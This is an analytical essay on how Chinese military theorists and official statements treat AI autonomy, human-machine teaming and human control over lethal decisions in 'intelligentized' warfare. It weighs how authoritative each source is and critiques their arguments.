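# What Chinese military theorists write about machine autonomy and human control in war

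## Who writes about intelligentized war in China, and how much authority does each text carry?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, belongs to the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Its officers and scholars produce a large professional literature on how war changes. Since about 2016, much of that literature has dealt with "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and support. Xi has spoken about it, staff-college professors teach it, researchers at military institutes publish on it, and serving officers write essays about it for the army's newspaper. They disagree on how much a machine should decide. A quoted sentence may therefore express state policy or one colonel's opinion, and an English translation rarely shows which.

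### From mechanized to intelligentized war

Chinese theorists divide military history into stages. According to Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, the usual sequence is cold weapons (blades and bows), hot weapons (gunpowder), mechanized war and informatized war. Mechanized war relies on engines, armour and firepower. Informatized warfare, which Chinese doctrine treats as the prevailing form, joins sensors, networks and precision weapons into what PLA writers call an "operation system". The aim is to paralyse the enemy's system by striking command posts, radars and data links, without having to destroy its whole army. In intelligentized warfare, the form these theorists expect next, AI sorts large volumes of data, helps make plans and steers a growing share of the weapons.

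This periodization has official standing. The PLA and the Party leadership define the current "form of warfare" (战争形态), and their definition informs the military strategic guidelines, the Central Military Commission's basic statement of strategy. Puranen and Kukkola report that the guidelines now in force still name informatized war. The scheme also draws on the Marxist idea that forms of war grow out of material conditions, and it holds that an army that fails to adapt to the next form loses. A Chinese officer who forecasts machine command is thus often arguing for what the PLA should build, even where the text reads as description. Official sources give no date for the full arrival of intelligentized war, and the dates in circulation come from academic authors.

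### Loops, chains and the place of the human

Much of the argument about speed rests on the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American air force officer John Boyd devised. Each side tries to complete the cycle faster, so that the other keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. A kill chain is the sequence of steps against a particular target, from finding it to striking it and assessing the result. Chinese authors want China's operation systems to complete kill chains as quickly as possible, and they are interested in AI because people are slow at several of the steps.

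A separate set of labels describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, an officer must approve each burst from a gun that defends a ship against missiles. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one is involved once the system is running. Each label applies to a single function. A drone can fly and search with no human involvement while a person still approves its strike, so a promise to keep people "in the loop" means little until the writer names the function.

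Chinese theorists also write of human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share the work of command or combat, and of algorithmic warfare, in which they expect better algorithms, data and computing to decide the outcome. The cognitive domain is the perception, judgement and will of commanders, troops and publics, which PLA theory treats as a place where war is fought, like the sea or the air. The battlefield singularity is the predicted point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought.

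### What publication in each place implies

The Central Military Commission's military strategic guidelines are the most authoritative text. Joel Wuthnow, an analyst at the American National Defense University, explains in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that the commission updates them periodically but has not made them public in recent years. Outsiders therefore have to rely on less authoritative texts.

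Xi's speeches carry the most authority of any public texts because he chairs the Central Military Commission. They set a direction in a phrase or two and leave others to work out how to follow it, and the public usually sees a news agency's summary instead of a transcript. Defence white papers also carry the authority of the state, but they are written partly for foreigners. The preface to *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), published by the State Council Information Office, gives "helping the international community better understand China's national defense" as one purpose. A white paper is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to think, but weaker evidence of what it plans.

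Statements from the Ministry of National Defense are official but carry somewhat less authority, because the ministry handles the PLA's diplomacy and public relations, while the Central Military Commission commands the forces. The ministry's spokesmen also tend to be answering questions about the day's news, often news about the United States.

The textbooks of China's National Defense University, the PLA's senior staff college, rank next in authority, followed by the theory essays in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, points out that Party vetting and circulation throughout the force give the paper's contents an implicit authority. But publication there does not mean that the PLA has adopted a view. On 30 March 2021, for example, the paper's editors approved a column with differing views on whether "unmanned" would take the leading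 role in future wars. One contributor, Liang, expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat operations eventually, while the other, Hong, insisted that humans must hold the "right to fire".

Foreign news reports tend to omit this distinction. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily published an essay against letting AI replace human decisions. The South China Morning Post's account, which appeared in The Star as *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, attributed the warning to "China's military" and wrote of what "the PLA said" it preferred. The essay shows that the position was respectable inside the PLA at the end of 2024, but it does not commit the PLA to it.

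Journals such as *China Military Science*, the leading theoretical journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, carry the least authority but often give the most detail. Officers and researchers use them to argue at length for their peers. Publication implies little more than that the editors found an article competent and politically acceptable.

### Two books with one title

Foreign analysts cite the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) more than any other Chinese military text, and they regularly mix up its editions. Two rival institutions publish books with that title. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main institute for military theory and research, published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University published editions in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and August 2020. Specialists make this mistake too. Puranen and Kukkola credit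 the National Defense University with a passage from the 2013 edition, which the Academy published, as the Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Science of Military Strategy (2013)* confirms.

The slip matters because a difference between the 2013 and 2020 books may only reflect two institutes with different authors. To see what changed by 2020, one has to compare that text with the university's own 2017 version, as Wuthnow did. The newer book describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of its chapters on the individual services now call for intelligentized capabilities. The navy chapter, for instance, calls for progress on "intelligentized equipment", while the 2017 text mentioned only mechanized and informatized systems.

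Scholars disagree about how large this change is. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees "a decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict, while Wuthnow finds no fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy. The editors' postscript partly supports Mayer, since it gives the shift from informatization to intelligentization as a reason for the revision. But the new passage on intelligentization is in a section on informatized local wars and describes it as a feature becoming more apparent in them, which better fits Wuthnow's more modest reading.

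The book is also not binding. It does not set rules of engagement, order weapons purchases or authorize machines to fire. It is a core text for officers of senior colonel rank and above, and a team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the university's deputy commandant, coordinated the drafting. Wuthnow classes such volumes as teaching materials, not "doctrine" in themselves, but adds that their authors probably had access to classified documents, including the strategic guidelines. The book is therefore strong evidence of what future senior commanders learn, and indirect evidence of the strategy behind it. Directives come from the Central Military Commission, which issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020, three months after the textbook appeared.

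The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, goes further. On its page for the English translation, *In Their Own Words*, it calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. The institute also warns there that an automated engine produced the translation and that readers should expect errors. Anyone whose argument depends on a single English word, such as "autonomous" or "control", needs to check the Chinese.

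### The official line

The Chinese government's best-known sentence on the subject, "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", comes from the 2019 white paper. The Chinese word for "intelligent" there is 智能化, which specialists translate as "intelligentized", as in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, took the sentence as a hint that Beijing recognized a new form of war. But a few lines later the government wrote that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization and urgently needed to improve its informatization. It also set the goal of speeding up the development of an "intelligent military", without defining the term.

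The most specific commitment on human control concerns nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. For other military uses of AI, the two leaders asked only for prudence and responsibility.

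Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, made a broader statement on 11 March 2026. A reporter had asked about the US military's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI and its use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang answered that people must keep the leading role in military applications of AI, and condemned giving algorithms power over life and death. The Chinese and English versions differ in the ministry's bilingual text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, that people should lead military AI and keep it from running out of control). In the English, Jiang adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese lacks this clause and has only the principle that people should lead military AI (由人主导), which could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who merely supervises. Jiang also objected to AI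 that affects decisions about war "excessively", which leaves room for some influence.

Xi's message at home was different. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held a study session on military modernization, where Xi spoke after a lecture by an officer from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. Xi told the PLA to "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligentized military system, in the English wording of ThePrint's *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), does not mention human control of machines. It discusses the Party's absolute leadership of the army at length and makes fighting capacity the test of modernization.

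Less than two months later, on 24 September, Xi told President Donald Trump at the White House that the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) places the remark in a discussion of AI in general, not of weapons. The governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

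China's official statements roughly divide by audience, with human control emphasized to foreigners and unmanned weapons to the troops. But PLA Daily, whose main readers are soldiers, also prints calls for human control. The two messages are compatible, since an army can buy many more drones and still require an officer to approve each strike. It is unclear from the statements whether the PLA requires this, and China has published no strategy for military AI that might settle the question. Its national AI plan of 2017 mentions defence without detailing applications, Puranen and Kukkola note, whereas Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022. Metcalf likewise found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. China did submit a position paper on the subject to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, but it discussed humanitarian law and "AI for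 good" in general terms.

### How to read an indirect text

Because so little policy is public, analysts rely on the essays and journal articles. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, and recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, so a military researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will seldom write that the PLA should worry about it. Instead, Metcalf explains, the researcher will summarize Western scholars who raise the concern and leave colleagues to draw the conclusion.

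One of Metcalf's examples is a 2021 article by Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology. The PLA funded their research on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons, and they cited only publications from outside China. They concluded that the best current weapon system combines humans and machines. Metcalf treats such surveys as a clue to the PLA's own priorities. That is plausible, but scholars may also rely on foreign literature because it is open, while work on Chinese weapons is secret. A single survey of this kind proves little. It counts for more when Chinese officers raise the same worry in their own name, as Wu and Qiao did in PLA Daily on 28 April 2020. They warned that blame for a smart weapon's error would spread across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors until it became very hard to assign.

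Descriptions of the United States need similar care. Chinese authors usually present it as the leader in intelligentized war, and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* traces the rising share of American strikes that drones carry out. Such a passage may be a report on an adversary, a benchmark for the PLA, or a plea for funds, so it is not by itself evidence of a Chinese plan.

Newspapers and technical journals also serve different purposes. A PLA Daily essay is short and meant to instruct or rouse a general military readership, and it may raise a question just to get officers thinking. The 2021 column on unmanned war, for example, left open whether Liang or Hong was right. Specialist journals exist partly so that researchers can point out faults. In 2019, Cai and three colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences published a list of risks in a journal of military operations research,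 ranging from commercial AI systems that leak personnel data to a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. Such a list doesn't show that the PLA has decided to hold back, nor does an enthusiastic newspaper essay show that it has overlooked the risks.

Omissions in these texts are hard to interpret. Metcalf noticed that none of the Chinese sources on the ethics of military AI discussed the Party, although obedience to the Party dominates the PLA's writing on military ethics in general. Metcalf suggests that the writers took this obedience for granted. Xinhua's account of Xi's July 2026 speech doesn't mention human control, which may be for the same reason or because the subject did not come up.

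## Why do some PLA theorists expect machines to take over decisions?

### A Go match and its military readers

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the ancient Chinese board game Go. The journal *China Military Science* then held a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and its editors published a summary on 2 April. The participants included scholars from the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Citing this summary, Kania (2017) writes in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that the PLA expects AI to be as basic to the next form of war as information technology is to the present one, and that it fears a new "generational gap" with the American military.

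Later writers explained why AlphaGo's wins at Go mattered for war. In January 2017 Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, asked in an essay title whether AI would command future wars. Kania cites the essay for the view that the wins were a turning point, because a machine had managed analysis and strategy comparable to what war requires. In PLA Daily on 8 June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander.

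The comparison is weak in several places. Both Go players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas a commander works from partial reports that the enemy is trying to falsify. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself. Nobody can rerun a war that way, and the PLA, which lacks combat experience, would have to rely on simulations and exercises. AlphaGo's victory was evidence that a machine can judge a position better than a person can, but because Go players take turns, it didn't test whether people are too slow to make decisions in war.

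The interest in speed came partly from American research. Deep Green, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in the mid-2000s, aimed to generate courses of action and predict their results during a battle, and so "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". Kania found several Chinese articles that study it closely. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming specialist at the National Defense University, analysed it at length in a July 2016 lecture. A month later the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, writing in a Party journal, called on the PLA to use AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. A department of the commission is much more authoritative than a workshop, but Kania's account of its article includes no proposal to let machines make the decisions themselves.

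### Chen Hanghui's singularity

Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College makes the argument from speed explicitly in *人工智能：颠覆性改变“游戏规则”* ("Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game"), published on China Military Online, a PLA news site, on 18 March 2016. The essay's best-known word is 奇点, "singularity". Kania prints this and a few other terms in Chinese and paraphrases the rest, so the English sentences that circulate as Chen's prediction are Kania's wording.

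In that paraphrase, AI and the closer joining of people and machines (人机融合, "human-machine integration") let an army decide faster. Each side wants the initiative, so the tempo of operations keeps rising. The human mind does not speed up, and at the singularity it can no longer keep pace. A commander who insisted on making every decision would then slow their own force. Intelligent machines therefore become the main fighters and armies reorganize around them, while people remain as planners, administrators and commanders.

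Chen thus expects commanders to still have a role after the singularity, but not to take part in each separate combat decision. Kania also writes that they would keep ultimate authority and supervise from "on the loop". That sentence has no footnote of its own and comes between two that Kania attributes to Chen, so the idea could be either writer's.

Parts of the argument are doubtful. Chen treats combat as if it moved as fast as its fastest component, but ships, trucks and ammunition still take hours to arrive. A computer that finishes a plan in one second gains a brigade little if the brigade needs until morning to carry it out. Speed matters most where everything else is already fast, as in missile defence, jamming and cyber operations. Fast decisions also have to be good ones, since a force that reacts within a second to a decoy helps the enemy. Nor does technology reorganize an army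 by itself. *军规先于算法* ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), an essay published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, makes this point and says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command.

Despite these doubts, the argument about competition still holds for the parts of a battle that do run at machine speed. There, a side that waits for a person will lose to one that doesn't, and neither can safely slow down alone. The reasoning also appears outside China. In *Hyperwar*, the American analyst Scharre also uses "singularity" for a war that people can no longer keep up with.

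### What Kania inferred

Kania concluded that China's military might be "less adverse" to removing people from the loop if that brought an advantage. Kania does not attribute this forecast to Chen or any other Chinese author. People who quote it tend to leave out two qualifications: the PLA recognizes the importance of human-machine collaboration, and it probably worries about keeping its systems controllable.

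In June 2017 Kania wrote in The Strategy Bridge, an American online journal, that keeping a human in the loop might at some point become "a liability". The idea is plainly Kania's own speculation there, but in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, published the same month, it directly follows a sentence about what "certain PLA thinkers" anticipate, and a reader can easily take it for theirs. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* later quoted that passage under a headline that said humans are obsolete.

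The forecast rests mainly on how the PLA commands. Its senior officers tend to keep decisions at the top, and modern communications have let them bypass the levels in between and direct small units, a habit called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania reasoned that leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer to rely on a machine. By November 2017, Kania had added that leaders who will not delegate to a junior officer may not delegate to software either. The Party also has reason to be cautious, since Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots that called the Party corrupt and incompetent. Kania concluded that an early move to "full" autonomy was unlikely.

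The same facts about command culture support both predictions, so they cannot show which is right. Kania also noted that the PLA had then published little on legal and ethical limits, a gap that the later articles in Metcalf's survey have partly filled.

Chen also does not mention that an army can speed up decisions without AI by letting its junior officers make them. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, suggests that this practice, known as mission command, may give American forces an advantage even if the two sides' technology is equal. If the PLA finds it hard to trust its junior officers, it has a stronger motive to automate than Chen's argument implies.

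### What Liu Guozhi endorsed

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi had far more standing than Chen. He directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which helps to steer the PLA's research. In a PLA Daily article of 7 March 2017, Liu, speaking as a delegate to the national legislature, said that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that AI would speed up military transformation. He said it would change units, equipment, styles of operation and the way an army generates combat power, and bring about a profound military revolution.

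Liu used the phrase 弯道超车, "overtaking on the bend", when discussing rivals. A driver who cannot pass on the straight may get ahead where the road turns, and the change in the form of war could similarly make an established lead in older systems count for less. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu added. The remark is about competition between armies, and it comes from an official whose job was to promote new technology.

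Liu also expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a human-machine hybrid (人机混合), which Kania cites as a reason to doubt that the PLA will rush to full autonomy. None of these statements endorses removing people, and a hybrid by definition includes them, but this does not guarantee that humans will approve attacks. Liu was describing how an army will think, and a force that plans with hybrid intelligence could still let some of its weapons fire without human supervision.

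### Speeding up one side and slowing down the other

In a race between two decision cycles, only relative speed matters. If one side needs ten minutes to observe, decide and act, and the other needs eight, the slower side can get ahead by cutting its own time to six minutes or by pushing the enemy's up to twelve. Algorithmic warfare shortens a side's own cycle by using better software to sort sensor data, propose plans and pass on orders. Cognitive-domain warfare lengthens the enemy's cycle by using deception, false information and psychological pressure to make enemy leaders hesitate, misread the situation or lose the will to continue.

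An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American outlet, calls the combined aim "cognitive advantage", the ability to adapt one's own forces faster than the adversary can, while paralysing the adversary's. Chinese theorists use a bolder term, "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权), modelled on older terms such as "space supremacy" (制天权). "Intelligence" here means the capacity to think, not spying. The National Interest quotes a Chinese prediction that "intelligence control" will replace control of "spaces" as war's centre of gravity. On that view, understanding what is happening when the enemy no longer can matters more than holding ground or airspace.

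Cognitive attack complicates the case for machine decisions. If enemy propaganda and deception can confuse a commander, software that feels no fear looks attractive. But the software depends on data that an enemy can falsify, and an operator who relies on it may be slow to notice. A side that slows its enemy through disruption also gives its own people more time to think.

On 26 August 2026, the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA described two articles that *China Military Science* had published that summer, in what appears to be a translated Bloomberg report. One author was Major General Zhu Xiaoqian (transliterated from the Ukrainian), head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, display the situation in real time, use algorithms to produce the best plans, and use AI to automate decisions as events unfold. Zhu also put cognitive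 warfare at the core of advanced combat capability and wanted the PLA to work with machines to outpace its opponents in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

The second article, by scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, was more cautious. They proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. "Automating" decisions goes further than "helping" with them, but the word passed through at least one other language before reaching the Ukrainian page, so the exact wording is not reliable. Given Zhu's rank and the journal's standing, Zhu's article is good evidence of what senior military educators want to develop.

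The 2026 articles continue an older line of thought. Iida Masafumi of NIDS, who surveyed PLA writing in 2020, found that PLA theorists expected commanders and AI to complement each other in "human-machine collaborative decision-making". Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting, while people would move to the rear and continue to decide strategy and command campaigns. *Chinese Cognitive Domain Warfare* (2022), from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, quotes at second hand a Chinese article that also says human fighters will "fade away" from the first line. The same article predicts that brain-machine interfaces and implants would produce "superman combatants", an attempt to help people keep pace with machines. Foreign summaries often confuse moving people away from the front line with removing them from the chain of command.

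### Two hundred drones and one operator

Chinese television reported in January 2026 that one operator can control more than 200 drones. As an illustration, not a description of any PLA procedure, suppose that each of 200 drones finds its own target and the operator needs ten seconds to review each target and approve the strike. The last drone would wait about 33 minutes, in which time a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour would travel about 33 kilometres.

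The wait equals the number of strikes times the seconds per approval, divided by the number of people approving. Approving all 200 strikes within a minute would take 34 operators, which defeats the purpose of giving one person a swarm. Cutting each approval to one second would reduce the wait to three minutes and 20 seconds, but hardly anyone can check a target that quickly, so the approval would be a formality.

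This illustrates Chen's argument, which depends heavily on what counts as one decision. If the 200 drones are attacking a single airfield, the operator can approve the whole raid in ten seconds. A queue forms only when the drones pick separate targets and each target needs its own judgement. Steering a swarm is also different from approving its fire, so the television claim is evidence only that the PLA wants one person to manage many machines.

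### Which decisions can speed justify handing over?

Time pressure is greatest in defence. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and comes into view 30 kilometres from a ship leaves the crew 30 seconds to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each interception could approve three, and a fourth missile would get through. Kania notes that air defence and shipborne missile defence are already highly automated. The system's task is also narrow, because its targets are incoming objects in a known area and the enemy has already chosen to attack. Mistakes can still kill people, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, but waiting for human approval may mean losing the ship.

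A decision to attack usually has no such deadline. The attacker picks the moment, and the staff may have studied the target for days. A bridge will still be there if an officer takes ten more minutes to approve a strike on it. A machine's speed can help to plan the strike or guide the missile, but it is no reason to let the machine decide whether to attack. Chen's premise therefore supports handing over some reactions to machines, but not the choice of whom to attack.

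The difficult cases are in between. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for only a few minutes, and operators cannot authorize a drone's strike if the enemy has jammed its radio link. An army that refuses to delegate in such cases will miss some targets. Measuring reaction times cannot show how many misses are acceptable, because that depends on the value of the targets and the consequences of mistakes.

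If each side believes that the other's machines could disarm it in a first strike within minutes, the decision to attack could also begin to feel as urgent as a defensive one, such as shooting down a missile. Handing machines the decision to attack would be most dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war.

### The 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, the wargaming specialist who had studied Deep Green, raised that fear in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. Both belonged to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Their essay, *AGI带来的战争思考* ("Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"), argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, would favour the attacker, make striking first the best defence, and so raise the risk of war.

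The essay repeats Chen's premise. Rong and Hu expect AGI to react far faster than people and to know far more, and they predict swarms of highly intelligent autonomous weapons that are hard to defend against. But they do not adopt Chen's conclusion that machines will push people off the battlefield. They present it as something that "some say" and respond with questions. They also doubt that faster machines would make war clearer. They expect AGI to reduce some miscalculation, but think its opacity and the lack of experience with it would create a new "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident.

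Rong and Hu write that AI must remain under human control and that nobody can outsource all ethical, political and decision-making questions to it. That is close to the paper's usual line, which Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls a promise that it may no longer be able to keep. But Rong and Hu don't answer their own question about whether AGI should have the authority to fire. They write that if people withhold it, the weapons lose much of their deterrent effect, and if people grant it, machines with no stake in life or death decide who lives and who dies.

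## Which decisions do they give to machines, and which do they keep for people?

Most PLA writers discuss how to divide work between software and officers, but do not directly address Rong and Hu's question about the authority to fire. They describe two forms of human-machine teaming. In shared command, the software drafts options and the commander chooses. In shared combat, crewed and uncrewed aircraft, ships or vehicles fight as a group. A writer may want a lot of machine autonomy in combat but very little at headquarters.

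### Sharing command

Hybrid intelligence (混合智能) is the Chinese term for people and AI directing operations together, each supplying what the other lacks. According to Iida in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Li Minghai of the National Defense University set out the usual division of labour in PLA Daily on 15 January 2019. Li assigns data processing to machines, because they are fast and precise and do not tire, and high-level decisions that call for some artistry to people, because they are more creative and flexible.

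Puranen and Kukkola, citing a 2023 text by Nie, describe how this might work at headquarters. The commander sets broad objectives, an "intelligent command support system" returns several plans, and the commander picks one and develops it further. Suppose a commander wants an island's radars out of action by dawn, and the system offers three plans, using missiles, jamming or drones. The commander makes a real choice, but the software has already discarded every other plan, and an officer cannot easily ask for an option they never saw. The commander's freedom to rework the chosen plan is a safeguard only if there is time to do so.

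Other writers want commanders and computers to be more closely joined. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors wrote in PLA Daily on 21 January 2020 that command computers were still external tools, but that a future "command brain" (指挥大脑) would fuse with the human one. In China National Defense Daily on 13 February 2019, Dong Jianmin called for a system that would, without being asked, prompt commanders to make decisions based on the latest picture of the battle. Such a system would influence when commanders decide as well as which options they can choose from. Iida found at least three Chinese terms for joint decisions by people and machines, and took the lack of a settled term as a sign that PLA writers had not agreed on who should do what.

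### Sharing combat

Puranen and Kukkola report that Chinese scholars place present technology at the stage of "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同), in which autonomous systems work beside people and under their supervision. The familiar combat example is the "loyal wingman", a drone that flies with a crewed fighter. According to CSBA, Chinese strategists expect autonomy to go furthest in the air, where crewed "mothership" fighters would direct autonomous drones. The PLA already has some of the equipment. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) point to footage of a GJ-11 drone working with a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage is evidence that the two can fly together, but it does not show who would release the drone's weapons.

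People have less to do when machines attack in swarms. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in PLA Daily in 2024 about cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft that overwhelm defences by attacking in large numbers. A "cluster autonomous decisionmaking" system would give each machine its task "according to operational objectives", in Wang and colleagues' translation. People would presumably set those objectives.

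Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming went further in PLA Daily on 6 December 2019. They expected unmanned systems to autonomously search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack, yet they presented this as part of "human-machine joint operations". So a writer who praises human-machine teaming may mean a pilot who directs every drone, or a staff officer who sends out a swarm and waits for results.

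Units still have to learn to use such equipment. In PLA Daily on 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng wrote that algorithms were becoming deeply involved in allocating fire, but complained that some units with new equipment still planned by old experience and habit. Zhang warned that without shared data and trained people, smart weapons are only scattered "technological ornaments" (科技摆件). Zhang wanted all training to include coordination between crewed and uncrewed systems, which suggests that some did not yet.

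### Dividing decisions by level

The division that Iida found, with machines fighting and people commanding from the rear, is clearest in a 2018 article by Li Fenglei and co-authors in the journal *Unmanned Systems Technology*. They assigned tactics, the conduct of particular fights, to machines. They left people in charge of campaigns, which are linked operations in one theatre, and strategy, which concerns the war as a whole. Li worked for the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state arms maker with an interest in selling unmanned systems, not for the PLA.

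Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences gave a more detailed scheme in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019. They expected AI to take the central role at the tactical level because it reacts much faster than people. They counted selecting targets and authorising attacks as tactical decisions, and said that the transfer of this authority to AI was accelerating. They wrote that command systems for air defence, missile defence and network defence should be authorised to act by themselves, but that people should take direct command of a tactical action if it is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.

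Yuan and colleagues would give AI only part of the authority at the campaign level, which covers planning operations, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources. People would keep firm control of strategy, including decisions about personnel, when combat starts and ends, and weapons that can cause mass casualties. AI would only assist with those decisions, however much it improved. Li Minghai, by contrast, wrote in the January 2019 article that AI might make strategic decisions with no human involvement if neural networks advanced far enough.

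Yuan and colleagues are unusually frank in placing permission to attack among the decisions that machines are taking over. They also assume that low-level decisions have limited consequences. Permission to fire on one aircraft is a tactical matter, but if the aircraft is an American patrol plane over the South China Sea, the shot could start a war, and their scheme reserves the timing of war for people. The exception for politically sensitive cases is meant to cover this, but the case must be recognized as sensitive before the weapon fires. When a crew has 30 seconds to respond, either the software must recognize it or people must have written the exception into the software's rules beforehand.

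### The 2020 textbook

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is more authoritative than any of these articles, but analysts have drawn less specific points from it. The usual English version is a machine-assisted translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI). Puranen and Kukkola report that the book notes that drones had come to carry out a third of American strikes. They also list it among the official sources that describe intelligentization as in its earliest phase.

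Mayer reads the textbook as saying that human-machine collaboration gives an army an advantage in decision-making, and that AI speeds up centralized decisions instead of delegating them. The second claim fits the PLA's habit of keeping decisions at the top, but Mayer supports it by citing the American scholar Taylor Fravel, not the textbook. Mayer also writes that the PLA treats artificial general intelligence as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, and cites a Chinese article from 2024, four years after the textbook appeared. The claims about centralized decisions and artificial general intelligence are better read as Mayer's inferences than as doctrine. Mayer quotes no passage on who must approve a strike.

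### How long the division is meant to last

Some writers treat the present division of work as temporary. According to Puranen and Kukkola's summary, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng predicted in 2021 that intelligentized war would develop in three phases. In the "germinating" phase (萌芽期), which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine tasks such as intelligence analysis. In the "developed" phase (发展期), around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly fight without their commanders in the loop. In the "mature" phase (成熟期), which has no date, artificial general intelligence takes charge of whole formations and decides by itself how to design and conduct operations.

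These dates are two scholars' estimates, not a PLA schedule, and the technology may not follow them, as the television report of 200 drones under one operator suggests. Hu and Sun's sequence is more useful than their dates. They expect machines to take over analysis first, then individual engagements, and finally the design of operations, which Yuan and colleagues would leave largely to people.

In 2022, PLA Daily published two views of the future human role, both summarized in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a newsletter from the American research organization CNA (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter 2022). The title of one article called "human-on-the-loop" the development trend of intelligentized command systems. The article treated having a human in the loop as an intermediate stage that technology would lead armies to abandon. The other article, by a researcher at the PLA's Naval Research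 Academy, urged readers to pay attention to the role of humans in unmanned operations. The researcher argued that people would remain integral to developing the technology, planning operations and carrying them out.

The two articles are largely compatible, although they seem opposed. Someone who helps design a drone, plans its mission and watches it fly is on the loop and also has an integral role at every stage the naval researcher named. The articles would conflict only if an integral role in carrying out the operation meant approving each shot, and in their summary, Kerrigan and colleagues do not say that the researcher required this.

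By 2026 the idea of a progression had become more explicit. On 14 July PLA Daily published a call for a leap in "intelligentized command and control" to suit a more complex and fiercer battlefield. A PLA Daily essay of 18 October on "flexible command" proposed "dynamic authorization" (动态授权), on condition that command stays centralized and unified. Authority would presumably widen or narrow as the fight changes. The term could apply to junior headquarters as well as to machines.

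Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng gave the fullest statement in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026, when they described how combat systems would evolve. In their account, people move from approving actions level by level "in the loop" to supervising and intervening "on the loop", and may (可能) eventually move "out of the loop". People would change from operators into "rule designers and final arbiters" (规则设计者和最终裁决者), who concentrate on strategic judgement, risk and ethical choices. Machines would take over tasks such as tracking the situation, processing data and penetrating dangerous defences.

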